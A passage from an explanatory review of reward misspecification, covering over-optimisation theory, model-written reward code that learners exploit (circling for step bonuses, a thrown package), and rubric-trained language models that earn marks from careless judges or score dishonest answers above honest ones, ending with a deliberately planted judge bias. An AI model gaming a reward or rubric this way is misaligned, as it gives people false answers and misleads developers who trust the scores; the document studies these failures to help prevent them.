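A simpler safeguard is to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the proxy is presumably most accurate. Developers often do this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

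*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail completely. The paper treats the proxy as the true value plus an error, and whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability falls very fast, but in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large errors remain a real possibility.

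Suppose the starting policy produces an output with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy behaves as before 99% of the time and produces outputs with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score rises by more than 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.08. It could get the same gain by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. With ever larger and rarer errors, the average score can go as high as anyone likes while the policy stays almost identical to the original, and so does almost no better at the real task.

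When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty instead improves the true result without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar contrast in a model without a penalty. Normally distributed errors do little damage, but if the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scorers.

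Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for bizarre inputs with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, a tiny gain for a KL divergence of more than 13. But they examined only two models, and the reassuring theorem assumes that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

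A reward with a maximum rules out this particular catastrophe, though not ordinary over-optimisation, so it is useful to check reward code for one. The rotation component of Eureka's hand reward cannot exceed 1, and a ten-point rubric cannot award more than ten. A term that divides by a distance has no maximum, and neither does one that rewards speed in a simulator with occasional glitches.

### More capable learners

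In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a proxy reward that works for one learner also works for a more capable one. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They varied the size of the learner's neural network, in some settings by a factor of up to 10,000. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the learner became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

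In one case the learner controlled a car that was joining a highway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped on the ramp. Stopping kept the highway traffic moving fast, which raised the average speed, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

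The highway proxy was unusually bad because it correlated negatively with the true reward. In most other cases, Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation, even in trained learners that were hacking the proxy. Checking that the two rewards rise and fall together is therefore weak protection, especially if the check uses early or small learners.

More capability did not always hurt. One proxy for the video game rewarded a plane for surviving and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some learners also found a bug that held the plane still at the start. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one over-optimised no more than the smaller. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the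 same KL divergence.

These results are compatible, and two sizes of language model are too few to establish a trend. Size itself may matter less than whether it lets a system find a new strategy. The small highway networks never parked on the ramp, so a designer could not have foreseen that behaviour from their results. Better training methods can have the same effect as larger networks. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated cheetah that learned to cartwheel, and did so much better than earlier runners that it broke the simulator.

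### Additions that leave the best policy alone

One kind of addition to a reward provably doesn't change which policy is best, even though it isn't part of the goal.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), start with an added reward that does harm. A cyclist moves along a line of positions towards a goal, losing 1 point for each step and earning 100 for arriving. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point on each round trip and scores more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had already met this problem in practice in 1998, when they rewarded a learner for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around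 the starting point.

The solution is to deduct on the way back what the reward adds on the way out. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds this amount for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The $\gamma$ is the same discount factor as in the return. (This $F$ is the usual symbol for the added reward and has nothing to do with the fitness function.) If the cyclist's potential increases by 3 with each position and there is no discounting, a step forward adds 3, a step back subtracts 3, and a round trip adds nothing. In general, the added terms along a path sum to

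$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs. Each policy's return changes by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

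Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward design to additions that lack this form. They also proved that any change without this form, except rescaling the whole reward, can make the best policy worse in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know something about their own environment.

Few rewards used in practice have this guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robot learning relies on simpler additions that lack it. In Eureka's hand task, the learner is rewarded at every step for being close to the target, whereas a potential-based version would reward it for getting closer. The guarantee also protects only the reward that the designer started with, so shaping added to the CoastRunners score would leave the lagoon as attractive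 as before. The guarantee doesn't apply to Eureka's programs, because they replace the fitness function during training instead of adding to it.

### Errors that do no harm, or help

The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' grid world was not potential-based, and it helped a great deal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how a reward that is wrong by the designer's own standard can train a language model better than the correct one.

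They analyse policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, which raise the probability of outputs that score above the current average. In the simplest version of their model, the speed at which an output gains ground is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all the others −1. The language model starts out giving the mediocre answer 30% of the time and the best one 1% of the time. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages are 1.24 for the mediocre answer and 1.44 for the best. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 0.372 and 0.0144, so the mediocre answer gains ground about 26 times as fast.

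The mediocre answer soon takes up nearly all the probability, including most of what the best answer had. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, and learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the model learns the best answer without this delay.

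Other errors make little difference. If an output's score is wrong but still below the average at the start of training, training usually doesn't make that output more likely. A wrong score also matters little if the model almost never produces the output, though the proof of this covers only a limited amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer the output has to be, so an exploit that is harmless in a short run may cause harm in a longer one.

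The analysis assumes a very simple policy, a single prompt and exact knowledge of how to improve, but an experiment with a real language model gave it some support. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave one point for following both and nothing otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. In other cases, partial credit taught both and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Which reward works better depends on what the model can already do, and whoever writes the reward, human or model, often doesn't know that.

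### What to expect of a reward that a model wrote

These results hold whether a person or a model wrote the reward, so a model-written reward starts with no special disadvantage. Either kind is almost certainly hackable if it ranks any behaviour differently from the way the designer would. A better author can reduce the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which makes the true reward less likely to fall during training and delays any fall.

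The theory gives developers a reason to be careful about how they use author models, because a long search like Eureka's can over-optimise a flawed fitness function even if no learner trains for long.

Numbers also make the worry about correlated mistakes more definite. Suppose a developer averages the scores of 100 tests, each with an error of variance 1, and the errors of any two tests have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average has variance

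$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{100}$$

If 100 engineers make independent mistakes, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance falls to 0.01. If one model writes all the tests and $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance is still about 0.5, and another thousand tests from the same model would hardly reduce it. Even if each of the model's tests had half the error variance of an engineer's, the engineers' set would be far better.

The 0.5 is invented, however, and no theorem can supply the real figure. Finding it requires experiments on rewards that models have written. The same is true of the angle between a model-written reward and what its designer wants, and of whether the reward's code contains a term that a glitch can push into the millions.

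## What has gone wrong in reward code written by models?

Researchers who study model-written rewards have mostly asked practical questions: which mistakes models make, how much harm the mistakes do and which checks catch them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give the most detailed catalogue. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who surveyed reward hacking.)

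The researchers worked mainly with MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey, the learner has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and the game rewards it only for reaching the goal. On an eight-by-eight grid, learners trained on the game's own reward reached the goal in 2.3% of episodes. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, write code that adds rewards along the way.

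Two mistakes recurred in the reward code. One is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. The other is misuse of the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 and 1 for turning and 2 for moving forward, and some programs used the wrong numbers or relied on information that the game doesn't provide. A third mistake, setting bonuses too small to guide the learner, was rarer and harder to distinguish from a simple failure to learn.

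The misreadings came from prompts that only summarised the interface. When the researchers listed all seven actions and all the available information, none of the programs they then tested used an invalid action number or an undocumented field. Checking for those errors wouldn't catch a valid number used for the wrong action, but the result suggests that much of the problem was poor documentation.

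### How a bonus of 0.02 can outweigh the goal

One reward program for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward action. The learner moved in circles and collected a high total reward, but it reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

The discount factor was 0.99. Assume that an episode lasts at most 640 steps and that the goal is worth 1, minus a small deduction for time. A learner that moves forward until time runs out earns

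$$0.02 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{639}) \approx 2.0$$

A learner that reaches the goal at step 30 collects the forward bonus for at most 30 steps, which comes to about 0.52. The goal itself is worth about 0.96 by then, and discounting reduces that to 0.72. The total is about 1.2, so under this reward the learner does better by never finishing. (The sum leaves out any other bonuses in the program.)

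Turning earns nothing, so a learner that walks in circles gets less than 2.0. If it walks a square with two steps to a side, two-thirds of its actions are forward moves, so it still earns about 1.3. The figure of 1.2 is also too high, because the route to the goal includes turning, picking up the key and opening the door.

With a bonus of 0.01 instead of 0.02, walking forward for ever would be worth almost the same as finishing. The constant is therefore too large by a factor of about two, and a reviewer who saw 0.02 next to a goal worth 1 could easily think the bonus was negligible. Potential-based shaping would have prevented the problem, but the researchers did not require it.

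### One attempt, and then a few more

Wang and colleagues ran each method ten times, with a newly written reward each time, and measured success over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes. The table gives averages for five of their nine grid worlds. "After refinement" means the model could revise its reward up to three times, using results from short trial runs. People wrote the rewards in the last column and tuned the size of the bonuses.

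| Task | Game's reward only | Model, one attempt | Model, after refinement | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The 58.3% average for DoorKey is misleading because individual rewards tended either to solve the task or to fail badly. When the researchers trained ten learners on one generated reward, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points when they trained on ten different rewards from the same model and prompt. Almost all of the variation on this task came from which reward program the model wrote. On KeyCorridor, the reward accounted for perhaps half of the variation, though that estimate is very uncertain.

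In LavaGap and FourRooms, learners did best with no added reward at all. The human-written reward for FourRooms did worse than the model's.

One DoorKey run shows how refinement works. The model's first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step holding the key. Learners succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. The model removed the reward for holding the key and added one for getting further across the grid than before. Success rose to 67%, then to 78% after another revision. The final version gave no reward for progress but penalised learners for going 60 steps without any. After full training, the success rate reached 99%.

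### Warnings that fire for the wrong reason

Between attempts, the model received the results of the trial run and automatic warnings. One warning appears when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, as happens when a learner walks in circles. Another appears when both figures are below 0.1, a sign that the bonuses may be too weak. A third, for stalled progress, requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it could not appear in the 500-episode trial runs.

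The first warning can also appear when nothing is wrong. A learner that has found the key and opened the door, but has not yet learned the rest, may also have a high reward and a low success rate. When Wang and colleagues turned this warning off, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They took this as a sign of false alarms, but each figure comes from only three runs. Differences this large can evidently arise by chance, since in the same test success fell from 71% to 18% when they turned off the warning for stalled progress, which had never appeared.

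The evidence of false alarms is much clearer for two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no pass mark, so the software recorded a success rate of zero every time, while the average reward was around 2,000. The model therefore received a warning of reward hacking in every round and responded by removing useful parts of its reward. The researchers replaced the rule that triggered these warnings with one that looked for falling or flat returns during the trial run. The false alarms stopped, but the robots did no better than with the model's first attempt. Hopper did best when the researchers ignored the model's rewards and trained for longer on the original reward.

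The warnings may not have been the main reason for the gains in the grid worlds either. When the model got only the figures and a request to improve the reward, KeyCorridor success was 11.5%. Adding a general list of common mistakes, which a designer could have supplied before any training, raised it to 70.7%. Then adding the specific warnings raised it to 86.7%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

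Wang and colleagues tested this with three author models by putting the list and the full interface description into the first prompt. This table gives the average success rate on the first attempt and after refinement.

| Author model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, refined | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
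| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences between first and refined attempts was statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. Diagnosis also did not clearly beat selection. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, Haiku did slightly better on average when the researchers had it write two rewards and two revisions and kept whichever worked best than it did with diagnosis.

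Better documentation and a stronger model writing the reward code seem to prevent many bad rewards. But these checks depend on a reliable measure of success. Success is easy to measure in DoorKey because the learner either reaches the goal or doesn't, and how it gets there doesn't matter.

### The thrown package

How a robot does a task often matters. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact and pushing it to a target. They used Eureka's loop to write one set of rewards, and the robot trained on those rewards threw the package to the target instead of pushing it.

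The throw counted as a success because the test checks only whether the box is within 10 centimetres of the target, measured along the floor. It doesn't check how the box got there or whether it was still moving. The throw didn't show up in Eureka's feedback, which was purely numerical.

The Reward Design Agent adds a visual review. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as getting behind the box and placing both hands on it, and writes a reward with components for each. After training, it reviews still images from the robot's attempts alongside the reward figures, scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. The system selects the reward with the highest average score in each round, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise both the subtasks and the code.

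In one round, the robot leaned its torso on the box and pushed it along. The review scored hand contact at 0.5 and described the leaning. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by a term based on whichever hand had the weaker contact, so a robot that pushed with its chest or with one hand would earn little for moving the box. Over the search, this task's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The robot was already getting the box to the target every time at an early stage, so the success rate alone would not have shown that the reward needed further changes.

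Lee and colleagues compared the methods on four HumanoidBench tasks and twelve tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Alignment here means how closely the behaviour follows the instruction.

| Rewards written by | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
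| People (benchmark's own reward) | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Both model-based methods used GPT-5 with the same instructions and computing budget. Seeing the robot made little difference on the short tabletop tasks, but the advantage on the humanoid tasks was large. In a separate test on two tasks, adding visual review accounted for most of the gain in alignment.

The alignment scores may be biased, however. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, assigned them by watching videos and rating each from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards to reduce bias. But the Reward Design Agent selects rewards by whether the resulting behaviour looks right to a model, while Eureka selects them by success, so a judge with similar blind spots would favour the Reward Design Agent. The scale is also unclear. The paper describes dividing the rating by 5, which can't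 give less than 0.2, yet it reports 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task. These problems wouldn't make a throw look like a push, but they make the size of the gap less certain than the two decimal places suggest.

Visual review can also miss mistakes in the code. Lee and colleagues print an early GPT-5 reward for the package task that contains both of the common mistakes from the grid worlds. One component, meant to reward standing upright, compares the height of the robot's pelvis with 1.65 metres, the standing height of the whole robot. A robot standing normally has its pelvis about a metre up, so it gets almost no reward from this component.

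The other mistake is flooding, where the per-step rewards outweigh the bonus for finishing the task. The reward function gives up to 1.1 per step and a one-time bonus of 8 for delivering the box, which ends the episode. A robot that stands upright behind the box and stops it just short of the target receives more than 0.5 per step. With the discount factor of 0.98 used for these tasks, that adds up to more than 25 over a few hundred steps, about three times the reward for delivering the box.

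One of the published attempts at this task ended that way. The box came to rest very close to the target, and the robot leaned on it until time ran out. The review attributed the unfinished task to imprecise placement, and the next revision dealt with the robot's hands. Later rewards did produce successful deliveries, though no one had diagnosed the problem.

### What two people saw in the videos

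Human ratings are a better test of whether behaviour matches what people want. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduced the BIRD benchmark, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of robots trained on model-written rewards. They scored each clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected) without knowing which method had produced it.

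They then measured the rank correlation between the completion ratings and the benchmarks' own scores. It is 1 if both put the clips in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm doing simple tasks) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Assistax (a robot assisting a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
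| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did. They saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave higher scores than the raters did, because it rewarded upright forward movement that they didn't consider walking. A low correlation can therefore mean that the score is wrong or that people can't see what matters, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

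Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the robots flailed frantically, and the raters scored all nine 2 or less out of 5 for naturalness. The study was small and both raters knew its purpose, but they were highly confident in every naturalness rating they gave on HumanoidBench.

The most worrying case is a robot in the Assistax benchmark that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward includes terms for contact force, but they didn't prevent this. The robot did poorly on a separate Assistax score based on human preferences.

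These robots scored highly on rewards that people wrote and that come with HumanoidBench and Assistax. Most of the methods in the study also used those rewards to choose among the model's programs. The robots learned from model-written reward code, but the scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place got similar scores without it.

Replacing the score with a judge model would not clearly help. For poor and middling policies, Claude Opus 5's scores were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters' were. For the best policies, its average error rose to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge gets less useful guidance as its policies improve. The model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and a person had to notice the problem and make new videos.

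### How experts write rewards

Human engineers also replace rewards given only for success with ones that give more frequent feedback, and adjust them by trial and error until the learner does well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed teams that had published papers on self-driving cars about how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that replied described some version of this process.

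*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study of experts designing rewards. One of the two problems it found was overfitting. The experts tuned a reward to the learning algorithm they were using, and such a reward may work badly with another algorithm. Eureka's loop does much the same when it keeps whichever reward did best with one algorithm.

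The other problem was that experts usually judged one step at a time. They chose a reward based on how good an action was in a given situation, but a learner maximises the total over many steps. The DoorKey program has this error. A forward step is mildly good on its own, and 0.02 seems a modest reward for it, but the rewards add up to too much over hundreds of steps. Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist rode in circles in 1998 because of a similar mistake by people.

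Small differences in weights can also make human-written rewards worse. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) describes volunteers who had a short time to write rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet. They could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward, much as a model that writes rewards does. Three of their rewards resembled the task's original reward except for the weights, and a standard learner did worse with them.

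### Are people or models better at it?

Human-written rewards had only 8% success on the humanoid tasks in Lee and colleagues' comparison. But the comparison was uneven, because the benchmark's designers supplied one reward per task, while each model-based search tried 40 on the humanoid tasks and kept the best. If Booth and colleagues are right about overfitting, the human rewards may also have done worse because they were used with a learner they weren't tuned for.

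People did much better where they had tuned the rewards for the experiment. In Wang and colleagues' grid worlds, the human-written rewards beat or roughly matched the model's first attempts on all nine tasks. They also did about as well as the model's refined rewards on most tasks, though KeyCorridor was a large exception, the only one.

*DEBATE2CREATE* (2026) had GPT-5.2 redesign simulated robots along with their rewards, and also tested the new rewards on the original robots. The new rewards beat the standard human-written ones on four of the five robots, by 4% to 29%, and did slightly worse on the fifth. The study scored each robot on its distance from its starting point, added up over time. The search had selected the new rewards using this same measure, whereas the standard rewards also account for things like energy use. The test therefore shows that models can write rewards that work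 well for a given measure, but not that they understand the task better than the people who wrote the standard rewards.

BIRD measured how much the two kinds of reward differ, using a distance that ignores potential-based additions and is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the rewards from most of the methods it measured were about 0.2 from the human-written reward, an angle of roughly 23 degrees. For a group of simulated robots that run, swim or reach for things, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, or about 35 to 53 degrees.

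These angles only roughly indicate the angle that matters for over-optimisation, because they describe the rewards themselves and not the policies' returns. They also measure the distance to a human-written reward, which may be flawed too. Model-written rewards that were closer to the human reward did not work better, and further rounds of revision mostly didn't bring them closer.

### Which mistakes are peculiar to models?

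Hardly any of the mistakes in the code itself are unique to models. People and models both write bonuses that add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, and both get weights wrong. People wrote the success tests that accepted a thrown package and a flailing walk. Misreading an interface looks more typical of models, because an engineer who doesn't know what action 0 does can try it, whereas the model often had only a short description. Most of these errors went away with fuller documentation, though GPT-5 still confused a robot's pelvis with the whole robot.

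The differences are more in how models work. A model that writes reward code gets information about the resulting behaviour only from its feedback. An engineer who watched HalfCheetah run would have ignored a warning that it was hacking its reward, and one who saw the package fly through the air would have known something was wrong without a success rate. Images help, but the BIRD study suggests that models are poor at telling good behaviour from very good behaviour, and neither people nor models can see contact forces in a video.

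Models are also inconsistent, which matters when nobody checks each reward. Given the same prompt, the same model wrote one DoorKey reward that taught the learner to solve the task and another that taught it almost nothing. Weaker models fail more often. In *DEBATE2CREATE*, 49% of the pairs of robot design and reward that GPT-5 mini proposed for a four-legged robot scored close to zero, compared with 16% for GPT-5.2. The final results were still similar because the search discarded the failures.

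Discarding failures works only if the success metric detects them. *DEBATE2CREATE* concludes that models can propose reward code but should not define the metric for judging it. That would guard against a model making the same mistake in both the code and the metric, as could happen in Cardenoso and Caarls' system. But the designer would still rely on a human-written metric, which may be as flawed as HumanoidBench's.

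## What goes wrong when models write the rubrics that train other models?

Reward code runs exactly as written, but a rubric needs a judge model to apply it, so errors can arise in two places. The rubric may omit or misstate something, or the judge may misapply a sound rubric. Improving one does little to fix errors in the other. For example, a better judge still won't score a criterion that the rubric omits.

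### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. The judge sets $s_k$ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the available marks that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The learner typically writes 8 or 16 answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

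In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of training models with rubrics to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic that guided training with one fixed, human-written list of principles for every task. Each prompt now has its own rubric, and models write most of them because thousands are needed.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) print a typical rubric in *Rubric Dropout*. It has 16 criteria for grading answers to a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion gives credit for saying that the injury is most common between the ages of 1 and 4. Two others seem unlikely to help a parent, since one requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and the other requires two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice each.

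### Full marks for a false answer

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The model-written rubric checked only the capital, so the answer got full marks.

A slightly longer rubric can do more harm. Suppose it gives 2 points for naming Paris, 1 for saying where the city is and 1 for clear language.

| Answer | Names Paris | Says where it is | Clear language | Reward |
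|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Paris, in northern France | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Paris, in Asia | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The average reward is about 0.92, so training makes the false answer more likely and the short, correct one less likely. The false answer does say where Paris is, so the error is in the rubric, not in the judge's scoring.

The designer could change the criterion to "says correctly where the city is". A careful judge would then give the false answer 0.75. A careless judge might see a location and award the point anyway, bringing the reward back to 1, but that error would come from the judge rather than the rubric.

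### Marks for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two errors. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using machine-written rubrics. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini (a cheap OpenAI model from 2024), and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement had to come from the judging. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the marks that the small model had only just started to earn and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

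With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. In medicine, the share rose by about 25 percentage points whether the learner had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, read claims into the answer that it never made, or accepted text that was only on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

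*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tested whether marks depend on content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned a mark, deleting the content that earned it and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the mark 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the relevant content, but probably not enough to explain figures this high.

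Loose wording can make it hard to tell whether the judge or the rubric is at fault. In one of Fan and Yoon's cases, the answer was supposed to ask where a patient lived but only mentioned that guidelines vary by region, and the judge gave it the mark. The judge is wrong if the criterion is "asks for the patient's location", but if it is "considers the patient's location", the mark is defensible and the rubric is at fault.

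Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the strong judge did. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, either could be right, so the 15% to 28% is not an error rate for the strong judge.

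The evidence against the weak judge is stronger. The rejected share kept growing, and the learner's score on an outside test, HealthBench, eventually fell. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations, and a model graded the answers here too, but it used rubrics written by physicians. The learner trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

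### What a stronger judge leaves unsolved

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the learner's medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric in front of them, the panel preferred the trained learner on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained learner on 78.4%. These are the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

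| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded. For example, the learner went from meeting 26% of the criteria for safety warnings to meeting 60%, while the panel's rating for safety fell slightly.

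With a weak judge, most of the harm seems to come from judging errors rather than the rubric's omissions. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. Switching to the strong judge removed more than half of the damage in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The rubric's omissions probably account for much of what is left, but this estimate is rough because the strong judge still makes mistakes and each figure comes from a single training run.

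No one checked the ratings made without rubrics against human opinion, and the panel's instructions may have biased them. The panel was told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it is close to the experiment's conclusion. The trained learner's false claims also need context, because answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

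Rubrics written by people have a milder form of the same weakness. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, put 76% of their weight on content and 22% on things to avoid. The panel compared the same two versions of the learner on HealthBench prompts, with and without the rubric. Its preference reversed in about 42% of the clear-cut cases, compared with 72% for the machine-written rubrics. Authorship may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts were different and the learner had not trained on the physicians' rubrics.

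A rubric can also reward a false statement. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that demand an answer the evidence can't support. One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based on documents that reported no prevention trials. The rubric, written by one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such figure scored 36.

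Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of these tasks and another model write answers designed to exploit the rubrics. A dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% of the tasks with the best model's rubrics and 26% with the worst model's. The tasks were traps, so ordinary prompts should produce lower rates. The figures also depend heavily on the model that decides which answers are dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, changing only that model's configuration raised the rate from 33% to as high as 76%.

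### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a learner starts to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a bias themselves. They raised the ordinary judge's 0-to-1 score by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The feature was a particular set of words, a warm closing phrase, a fixed layout or praise for the answer itself.

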